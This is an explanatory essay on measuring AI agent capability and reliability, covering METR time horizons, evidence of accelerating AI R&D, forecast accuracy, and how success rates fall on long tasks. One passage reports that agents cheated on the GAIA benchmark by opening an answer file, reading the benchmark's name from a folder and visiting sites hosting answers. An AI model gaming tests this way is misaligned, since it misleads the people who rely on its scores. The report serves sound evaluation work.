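When models saturate a benchmark, researchers need a harder one, but harder tasks cost more to build and are more difficult to score. For several months of 2026, METR could say very little about the strongest models because their time horizons had passed 16 hours, the most its suite could measure. People can easily mistake such a gap in the data for a pause in progress.

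### Whether a unit of capability exists

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis raised a more basic objection to both sides of this argument. He argued that no scale of capability has equal units, so whether growth looks exponential or seems to level off depends partly on the scale used.

Whether capability growth seems to be speeding up or levelling off depends on the scale used to measure it. For the five models in the table, growth is exponential in hours, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8, but steady in doublings, with a gain of 1 each time. In points on the 15-minute benchmark, progress slows down. All these scales rank the models in the same order, and nothing about the models makes one scale the true one. We can check that the step from 10 to 11 centimetres equals the step from 90 to 91 by laying the same ruler along both, but nobody has such a ruler for capability. Any formula that preserves the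 order gives another scale that fits equally well, so one can choose a formula that makes the line bend either way.

The same problem affects claims that progress has sped up or slowed down. When Epoch AI reports that the ECI has risen 90% faster since April 2024, it compares points gained high on the scale with points gained lower down. The comparison measures a change in the rate of progress only if a point represents the same gain in capability at both levels.

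The best models crossed the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes at about the time that Epoch AI finds METR's trend speeding up. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had one of about an hour. Part of the acceleration may therefore reflect the tasks rather than the models. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the ECI, which does not use human times, sped up in the same year.

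Lewis's objection is strong against using a chart to measure the growth of intelligence itself, but it matters less for practical questions. An hour of a software engineer's time is a good unit of work, and somebody has to pay for it. "The length of task that agents can finish doubled in about four months" is a factual claim about such work, and one can test it without deciding how much cleverer the agents became. It doesn't show that agents that can finish tasks twice as long are twice as capable, or that the next doubling will be as easy as the last.

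### Evidence that progress is speeding up

Two reports from November 2026 concluded that the pace had risen again. One of them, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR interviewed staff, and Anthropic let it see internal data that outsiders rarely get, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, and metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning.

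Drawing on all the evidence, METR estimated that capability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that builds better AI.) METR thought that AI doing research and development work probably caused most of the speed-up. That would be an important change from spring, when Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

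Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed which ones depended on redacted material. It also said much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. Anthropic has no control group, such as a second team with the same budget that does research without AI. Larger models, more computing power or good ideas from people could have raised the scores over the same months. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

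There is also some doubt about whether the chart shows a faster trend or a single jump. Claude Mythos belongs to a family of larger models than Opus, and making a model larger can raise its score once without changing the pace afterwards. Mowshowitz accepts that, with only the public models, one can argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate. But adding the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, because scores had kept climbing quickly after the jump.

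Capability could have both jumped and begun growing faster. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart without the mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. If so, the chart contains less independent evidence than its number of points implies. The difference between 1.63 and 1.9 is small relative to the interval, but the explanation matters for forecasting because a jump from a larger model raises next year's level without speeding up next year's progress, whereas a steeper slope does both.

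Cotra and Denain found a much sharper change at OpenAI in their note on pretraining loss, which METR published on 24 November. After February 2026, the pretraining loss of the company's models fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. This ended the slow stretch that had supported talk of a plateau. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, taken from its own code and kept out of training, so an easier test can't explain the change.

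A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), suggests a fairly ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a large stock of unused computing power. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from about March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. The dates fit, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's largest training runs take three to four months, and gw infers a gap of five to six months between Spud and the next model. gw doesn't claim to have proved this but calls it the "null hypothesis to beat".

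If the backlog explanation is right, the loss of OpenAI's models should return to a slower decline once the company has used up the postponed research and spare computing power. If instead AI now does enough of the research to speed up the whole process, the steep decline should continue. Less than a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, and Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 suggests that loss is not a reliable measure of what agents can do.

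METR's own horizons show nothing close to a sevenfold change. The November doubling time of 3.6 months includes models released after February, yet it is close to the rate METR had already found for 2024 and 2025. For tasks that agents carry out, the evidence is therefore stronger for a high, steady growth rate than for a new acceleration. The AECI result is still a serious reason to think the rate may be rising, particularly because it includes models the public can't yet use.

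### How forecasts have fared

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% horizon for the end of the year. At the time, the best model measured had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend and gave a median forecast of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

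Cotra withdrew this forecast on 5 March as much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had already reached a horizon of about 12 hours, and agents had built a web browser and a C compiler, which turns code into machine instructions. These projects would have taken a person weeks or months, although they had unusually precise specifications. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

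By September, models had a horizon of about a working week, counted here as 40 hours. That was already at the upper end of Cotra's January range but well short of the revised guess. Doubling every 3.6 months from early September, the horizon would reach about 86 hours by the end of December, which is within the margin of error of 100 hours.

Some earlier forecasts had been too high. Greenblatt had considered an eight-hour horizon possible by August 2025, but it did not arrive by then, and METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. For 2026, however, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz, who compares this with METR's estimate of about two.

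Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, published in October 2026, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but also underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but one predicted a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, and models had reached 94% by September. Percentages exaggerate such misses because benchmark scores rise fastest in the middle of their range, where a forecast that is a few months late can be off by dozens of points.

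## How success falls as tasks get longer

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The agent then completes an n-step task with probability p^n. At 99% per step, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 69-step task half the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time.

One can also turn the formula around. The number of steps at which the agent completes the whole task with probability s is ln(s)/ln(p):

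| Success per step | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 to 7 steps | less than 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

Each time an agent's error rate per step falls by a factor of ten, it can handle tasks ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this gain is hard to see on benchmarks made of short tasks. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps gains less than one percentage point, but the length of task it can finish half the time grows from 69 steps to 693.

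Whatever the error rate, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of one length succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks about 69 times shorter.

### A constant chance of failure per minute

Real tasks rarely come with a count of steps, so Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, counted minutes of human work instead. In Ord's model, an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, success halves with every extra T50 of task length:

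S(t) = 2^(-t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 25% of 32-hour tasks and 12.5% of 48-hour tasks. Similarly, an agent with an even chance of getting through one day's work has only a one-in-four chance of getting through two days' work.

The horizon for any success rate p is t = T50 × log2(1/p), which comes from setting S(t) equal to p and taking logarithms. The 80% horizon is 0.32 × T50, the 99% horizon is 0.0145 × T50 and the 99.9% horizon is 0.0014 × T50. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Beyond 99%, each additional nine makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

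The model fitted METR's 2025 data fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise. Ord also drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well overall as METR's logistic curves, with one adjustable number instead of two. Ord asked for a formal test of this.

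People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would under the model. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With that half-life, their success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the data mixed people of different ability, which would produce the same pattern.

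### One agent, two curves

A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon (T50) of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. On METR's logistic curve, the ratio between these horizons is 4^(1/k). That ratio is 8, so k is about 0.67. The 99% horizon is T50 × (1/99)^(1/k), which is 16 hours divided by 985, or about 58 seconds. With a constant hazard and the same T50, the 99% horizon would be about 14 minutes.

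| Success rate wanted | Horizon, constant hazard | Horizon, logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 58 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 2 seconds |

The constant-hazard curve has only one number to adjust, so it can't match both of the agent's known horizons, and it puts the 80% horizon far too high. Fitting it to the 80% horizon instead gives a half-life of 6.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 5 minutes. On tasks longer than 16 hours, the logistic curve gives higher success rates than the original constant-hazard curve, such as 28% rather than 6% on a 64-hour task.

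All of these 99% figures come from extending a curve far beyond METR's data. At 99.9%, the logistic curve gives a task length of two seconds, which is less time than a person needs to read most requests. Still, the calculation shows that an agent that can often do two days' work may be dependable only on tasks of a few minutes or less.

### How long the 99% horizon trails behind

If all horizons double at the same rate, the 99% horizon takes log2(T50/T99) doubling times to reach the 50% horizon's current length. That is 6.1 doubling times with a constant hazard and 9.9 on the invented agent's logistic curve.

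The invented agent has an unusually flat curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope on its original tasks of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which means that each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. In the formula used here, k is then about 0.87, and the delay falls between the other two:

| Curve | T50 divided by T99 | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
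|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 69 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Logistic, k = 0.87 | about 200 | 28 months | 54 months |
| Logistic, k = 0.67 | 985 | 36 months | 70 months |

If the invented agent came out in December 2026, its successors would start completing 16-hour tasks 99% of the time around October 2028 on the first curve and December 2029 on the last. In 2025, Ord estimated a delay of about four years for 99% and two more years for each further nine (such as 99.9%), because horizons then seemed to double every seven months. Horizons have grown faster since then, which roughly halves those delays.

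If every estimate of how long a task takes a human is too long by the same factor, the doubling time and the ratio of T50 to T99 don't change. ErnestScribbler found the doubling time to be robust. The weak points are the slope of the curve and the assumption that all horizons grow together.

There is good evidence for parallel growth up to 80%, since Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon. Above 80%, the assumption could fail badly because some failures may not depend on task length. An agent that misreads one request in fifty, however short the request, can succeed at most 98% of the time, so it has no 99% horizon even if its 50% horizon grows to a year. In March 2026, METR tried a curve with such a ceiling. It set the ceiling at 99.5%, partly because research on human reliability suggests that people fail at trivial tasks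 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that ceiling, there is no 99.9% horizon, however long the 50% horizon becomes.

### Whether the gap is widening

The delay would also lengthen if 50% horizons were growing faster than 80% horizons, as they appear to be in recent models. In early 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR published a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour, a ratio of about ten.

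METR's checks on its method suggest that much of this widening is an artefact. When METR counted Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks of under 15 minutes as successes, the gap shrank to about four and a half times. Correcting for noise in the human times also shrank the gap, to between five and six times with all four kinds of curve METR tried, though METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain.

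METR also tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model. Giving each model its own slope made the predictions slightly worse, when it should have improved them if newer models had flatter curves. The evidence therefore favours a stable gap of around five times, the middle row of the delay table. METR set aside the failures on easy tasks only to see how much they bend the curve, and those failures still matter to someone who leaves an agent alone with a ten-minute job.

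### Whether an agent that has got far is safer

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with the Weibull curve, which has a second adjustable number, the shape. The hazard is constant if the shape is 1 and falls as the task goes on if the shape is below 1. The shape was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. On this reading, an agent's risk of failing is highest early in a task, and an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

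This makes very high reliability look even further away. A Weibull curve through the invented agent's two known horizons gives it a 99% horizon of 24 seconds. On METR's real data the gap between the curves is larger, and the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as the logistic's. The logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible in principle and concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

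But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling curve of this shape doesn't mean any agent gets safer during a task. Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks. If the hazard were the same for all tasks, the rate would fall to 8% on eight-hour tasks, but it falls only to 36% because the agent still succeeds on most of the easy ones. The averages alone would therefore suggest that the hazard declines with time. Zhao proves that METR's curve is compatible with both a constant hazard and a rising one whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for most models.

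Repeated runs of the same task show that this mixture is real. METR found that GPT-5's results varied on only about a third of tasks near its horizon. It always solved another third and always failed the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, eight runs would all have agreed on fewer than 1% of tasks. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs agreed for 83% of combinations of model and task across METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

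A 99% horizon of 58 seconds therefore describes a task drawn at random from METR's mixture. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of two-hour job every week may find that the job belongs to the third that GPT-5 always solved. A handful of successes is weak evidence of this, because an agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 6% chance of passing eight runs in a row. The job may instead belong to the third that always fails, in which case running the agent again wastes money.

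Zhao also used repeated runs to test whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant within each task, an agent should succeed on both of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds on one run of an equally hard two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. Double successes should be more common than that if the hazard rises during a task, and rarer if it falls. In Zhao's main analysis, they were clearly more common for all five of the top models in METR's older data and for nine of the top ten in the newer data. When Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on, none of those ten showed a clear effect. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any version of the analysis.

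### Why steps get harder in a longer task

Zhao's test and p^n both rely on the assumption that the first hour of an eight-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task. Zhao checked this by giving 100 long arithmetic problems to the open model Qwen3-8B. In each problem, the model started from a digit and, at each step, multiplied by one number from a list and added another. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and Zhao ran each version eight times.

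The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a larger drop. Its success rate on the shared steps fell by 31 percentage points when Zhao doubled the task from 48 steps to 96. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop for the first model and about half for the second. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, or pieces of text, a tiny amount for current models.

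These are small models doing sums without tools, and nobody knows whether an agent debugging a program behaves the same way. If it does, p^n overestimates success on long tasks, because p falls as n grows.

Sinha and colleagues also found that models became less accurate on single turns as a task went on. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached, and named one word per turn. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but Qwen3-32B, the best of the models tested first, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs.

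To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the model made. Language models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them. Larger models were less affected by the length of the record, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

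Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more steps in a single turn. When asked for the sum of many words, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432. If the error rate per step is constant, those results correspond to about 99.99% and 99.95% accuracy per step, so GPT-5 could complete a task five times as long with per-step accuracy only 0.04 percentage points higher.

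Sinha and colleagues count a run as failed after a single error, which is also the assumption behind p^n. But agents can often recover from errors. In the booking example, the airline's site showed that the cheap fare was gone, and the agent chose another flight. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and fixes 90% of them, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. Recovery has improved over the years. When Kwa and colleagues read failed runs from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and from a newer model, they found that the older model tended to repeat actions that hadn't worked, while the newer one was much more likely to change course.

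An agent can recover from a mistake only if there is some sign of it, such as an error message or a failed test. A booking for the wrong Portland produces neither, so an agent that is better at recovery will still not correct such mistakes.

### Splitting a task and voting on each step

If long tasks make each step harder, one remedy is to give the model only one step at a time. Zhao tried a milder version, asking for steps 25 to 48 as a new problem that started from the correct value at step 24. The error rate fell back to that of a short task, but this method requires someone to know the correct value at step 24.

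In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to an extreme case of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution at once had usually failed beyond five or six disks.

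The researchers made a separate call to a model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call received only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning position on to the next call. In the simplest case, with one right answer of probability p and one wrong answer, the right answer wins with a lead of v votes with probability

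1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

If each call is right 99.9% of the time, one attempt at the puzzle would contain about a thousand mistakes. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per step, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right. If each call is right only 99% of the time, that lead gives a 34% chance, but a lead of four votes gives 99%. The lead required grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even very long tasks need only a few more votes per step. The system solved the puzzle without an error, using a small, cheap, non-reasoning model.

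The formula assumes that calls make mistakes independently. In two test runs on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong both times, which is encouraging, but one move in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared mistakes, the system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Voting can't remove a mistake that most calls make. If the booking agent takes "Portland" to mean Oregon, a hundred copies will probably all vote for Oregon.

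The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and decided in advance what counted as a step. All a call needs from earlier steps is the position of the disks, and there is one right move, so the system can compare votes exactly. By contrast, an agent debugging a large program has to work out its next step from what it has already tried, and two good engineers may fix the same bug with different code. Giving each call a longer piece of work doesn't solve this problem, because whole sequences of steps then have to match. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost rises exponentially with the number of steps per call, and they leave it to others to automate the search for good ways to divide a task.

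Splitting and voting can make an agent extremely reliable at routine work, such as filling in thousands of similar records, if its mistakes are mostly random. METR deliberately leaves out work that is easy to split, so the method does little to shorten the delay for the tasks on its chart.

### What each further nine costs

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's driver-assistance system, is less hopeful about how soon agents will become reliable. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. By his rough count, Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years.

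Sinha and colleagues treat the step from 99% to 99.9% as a small gain with a large reward. This is compatible with Karpathy's point that the step takes as much work as the much larger-looking one from 90% to 99%. On each curve, too, every nine above 99% takes roughly the same number of doublings, about 3.3 with constant hazard and 5 on the invented agent's logistic curve. Tesla's pace of 20 to 30 months per nine is also close to the two years that Ord calculated when horizons were doubling every seven months.

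The delay table is based on the assumption that reliability is a by-product of general progress, so when horizons double twice as fast, each nine takes half as long. In Karpathy's view, each nine needs its own work on failures too rare to have shown up before. A stronger model would prevent some of those failures, but developers would still have to find and fix the rest one by one, and a shorter doubling time would speed up that work much less. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at matching rates, which supports the by-product view, but only up to 80% reliability, and the first nine is 90%.

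## What reliability consists of, and whether it has kept pace

A success rate shows how often an agent fails but not in what way. Rabanser and colleagues built a set of twelve measures to fill this gap. They used it to test 14 models for a February 2026 preprint and 15 for the version they presented at the ICML conference that summer. They concluded that agents had become only slightly more reliable over two years of rapid gains in capability.

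### Two agents that both score 80%

Suppose two customer-service agents each handle the same hundred requests eight times, and both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The steady agent solves the same 80 requests every time and never solves the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any given request on each attempt.

Researchers can tell the steady agent from the erratic one with pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts. The steady agent's pass^8 is 80%, while the erratic agent's is 0.8^8, or about 17%. A similarly named measure, pass@k, is the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The steady agent's pass@8 is also 80%, but the erratic agent's is almost 100%, because it fails all eight attempts at a task only about once in 400,000 cases. Pass@k measures capability, and the gap between pass@k and pass^k is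 the share of tasks on which the result depends on luck.

An agent can have a low pass^k just because it can't do many of the tasks. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a score for steadiness alone, so they take p, the share of runs in which an agent succeeds on a task, and average this over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)^2

A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The steady agent therefore has an outcome consistency of 1, and the erratic agent has an outcome consistency of 0.6^2, or 0.36.

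The February version of this formula had a mistake, which four readers reported. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's public dashboard, explains that any task with mixed results scored zero. The scores of 30% to 75% that the group published then were in effect the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. They are still useful as that measure, and they show that even the steadiest agent had mixed results on about a quarter of its tasks. The corrected formula gives slightly high scores when each task gets only five runs. An agent that succeeds or fails by coin toss would score 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five tosses can't split evenly and sometimes come out 4 to 1 or 5 to 0.

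### The twelve measures

Outcome consistency is one of four measures of consistency. Two others compare the steps an agent takes on different runs of the same task. One compares the mix of actions, such as searches and file edits, and the other compares their order. The fourth measures how much the cost varies between runs. An agent that uses 1,000 tokens on one run and 50,000 on the next may succeed both times, but its users can't budget for it.

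Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. The researchers make tools time out or return errors, change the format of the data that tools return, or reword the request. For example, a traveller might ask for a flight "to NYC departing Friday morning" or "to New York City, leaving on Friday AM", and the agent should book the same flight. Each of the three measures divides the agent's accuracy under one of these changes by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

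To measure predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration measures whether that confidence matches the results. If an agent says it is 90% sure on each of 50 tasks and succeeds on 30 of them, its success rate is 60%, so its confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers pair every success with every failure and calculate the share of pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

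An agent can be well calibrated without being any help in finding its errors. If it is right 80% of the time and always claims to be 80% sure, its calibration is perfect, but a person can't use its confidence to decide which results to check. The third measure, the Brier score, rewards both qualities. With c for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it is

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)^2

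The agent that always reports 80% confidence scores 0.84. Another agent with the same accuracy scores 0.98 because it reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. A company could accept this agent's high-confidence results and have staff check the rest.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot, without any such warning, told a customer travelling to a funeral that he could claim a discount after the trip. The airline's policy ruled this out. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the answer and ordered it to pay damages.

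The last two measures concern safety, in the narrow sense of limiting the damage from failures. Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent follows every rule on a list, such as checking a customer's identity before opening an account. Harm severity is how serious any violations are. An AI model, GPT-4o, judges both by reading the record of the run.

The scores of the 15 agents on the dashboard, averaged over two benchmarks, show where they differ most:

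| Component | Measure | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on each run | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Consistency | Same mix of actions | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Consistency | Same order of actions | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Consistency | Same cost | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool failures | 0.81 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Changed data formats | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Robustness | Reworded requests | 0.76 to 0.96 |
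| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier score | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity (higher is milder) | 0.39 to 0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with violations of medium severity, still gets a high safety score of 0.97. If the rule is about refunds and the agent handles a thousand customers a day, it will break the rule for about 60 of them.

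Other researchers have chosen some of the same ingredients. Gupta (2026), in *ReliabilityBench*, also combines repeated runs, altered tasks and deliberate tool failures.

### How the Princeton group tested agents

The models in the conference version range from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both from early 2024, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026. Rabanser and colleagues ran them on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, looks up bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the group used the remaining 26.

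Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. It also faced five rewordings of each request, a 20% chance of tool failures, and changed data formats. The February study took about 500 benchmark runs. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each word, to zero. Results still varied between runs, for reasons such as rounding differences when a server handles many requests at once. Developers often use a higher temperature to get better results, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than in these tests.

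Before the final version, the group also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a file that the agent could open, a folder name revealed which benchmark it was taking, and some agents visited websites that host the answers. An agent that looks up the answer will be right every time, so cheating would have raised its consistency as well as its accuracy. The researchers fixed all three problems. They also fixed faults that had lowered agents' scores, including one that made every task with an Excel file fail.

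### Large gains in accuracy, small gains in reliability

Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton reports that the newest models were all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors, but that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.84 on τ-bench and only 0.61 on GAIA, where there are many more ways to do a task.

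Agents cope well with broken tools. Eight of the 15 score 1.00 on tool failures, after rounding. They cope less well with reworded requests, which is surprising because rewording seems a much smaller problem than an unresponsive server. Rewording barely affects most of the best models on τ-bench, but several lose a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that on an open-ended task, an agent that reads the request slightly differently may start a different search and reach a very different result.

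Calibration, or how closely agents' confidence matches their actual success rate, has improved a lot, particularly in Claude models, although nearly all agents remain far too confident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well their confidence separates the tasks they got right from those they got wrong, has improved much less. On τ-bench, most models did no better than chance, though Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse than older ones. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has a discrimination score of 0.54, which is close to guessing.

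Reasoning models are generally more reliable than other models, but their advantage in reliability is smaller than their advantage in accuracy. They are not clearly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. Larger models do better on calibration, robustness and safety, but smaller models are often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs.

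This is partly because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA shows four agents tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84. Three solve between 68% and 80% of the tasks, and the fourth solves 12.9%. A small model may look consistent mainly because it can't do most of the tasks. Someone choosing an agent should therefore also look at pass^k, which can't be higher than 12.9% for the fourth agent.

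### How much the gap depends on the scale

Accuracy and reliability have different scales, which makes it hard to say how far reliability lags behind accuracy. An agent that can do almost nothing still gets a high reliability score, because it fails consistently and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The weakest agent already scores 0.69 on reliability, so it has only 0.31 left to gain. The most accurate agent scores 63 points higher on accuracy but only 16 points higher on reliability. Reliability still lags when measured by how much is left to fix, but by much less than in the raw scores. From the weakest agent to the most accurate, the failure rate drops by about three quarters, from 83% to 20%, and the shortfall in reliability drops by about half, from 0.31 to 0.15.

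The two scores are also less separate than the Princeton group intended. Rabanser and colleagues write that they designed the measures so that gains in accuracy would not automatically raise reliability, but the Brier score can rise with accuracy alone. If an agent claims to be 90% sure of everything, its Brier score is 0.43 when it is right 30% of the time and 0.83 when it is right 80% of the time. Its overall reliability would rise by 0.13 without the agent getting any better at recognizing its own mistakes. That increase is most of the 0.18 gap between the best and worst agents on the dashboard, and about three-quarters of the gap comes from predictability.

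This is probably one reason why accuracy and reliability are closely correlated across the 15 agents. The correlation is about 0.92 on the dashboard's figures (1 would be a perfect straight line) and about 0.76 on GAIA alone. It is fair to say that reliability lags behind accuracy in these results, even though the two are related. Agents with similar accuracy still differ in reliability. Three agents that succeed on 50% to 53% of tasks have reliability scores of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.80.

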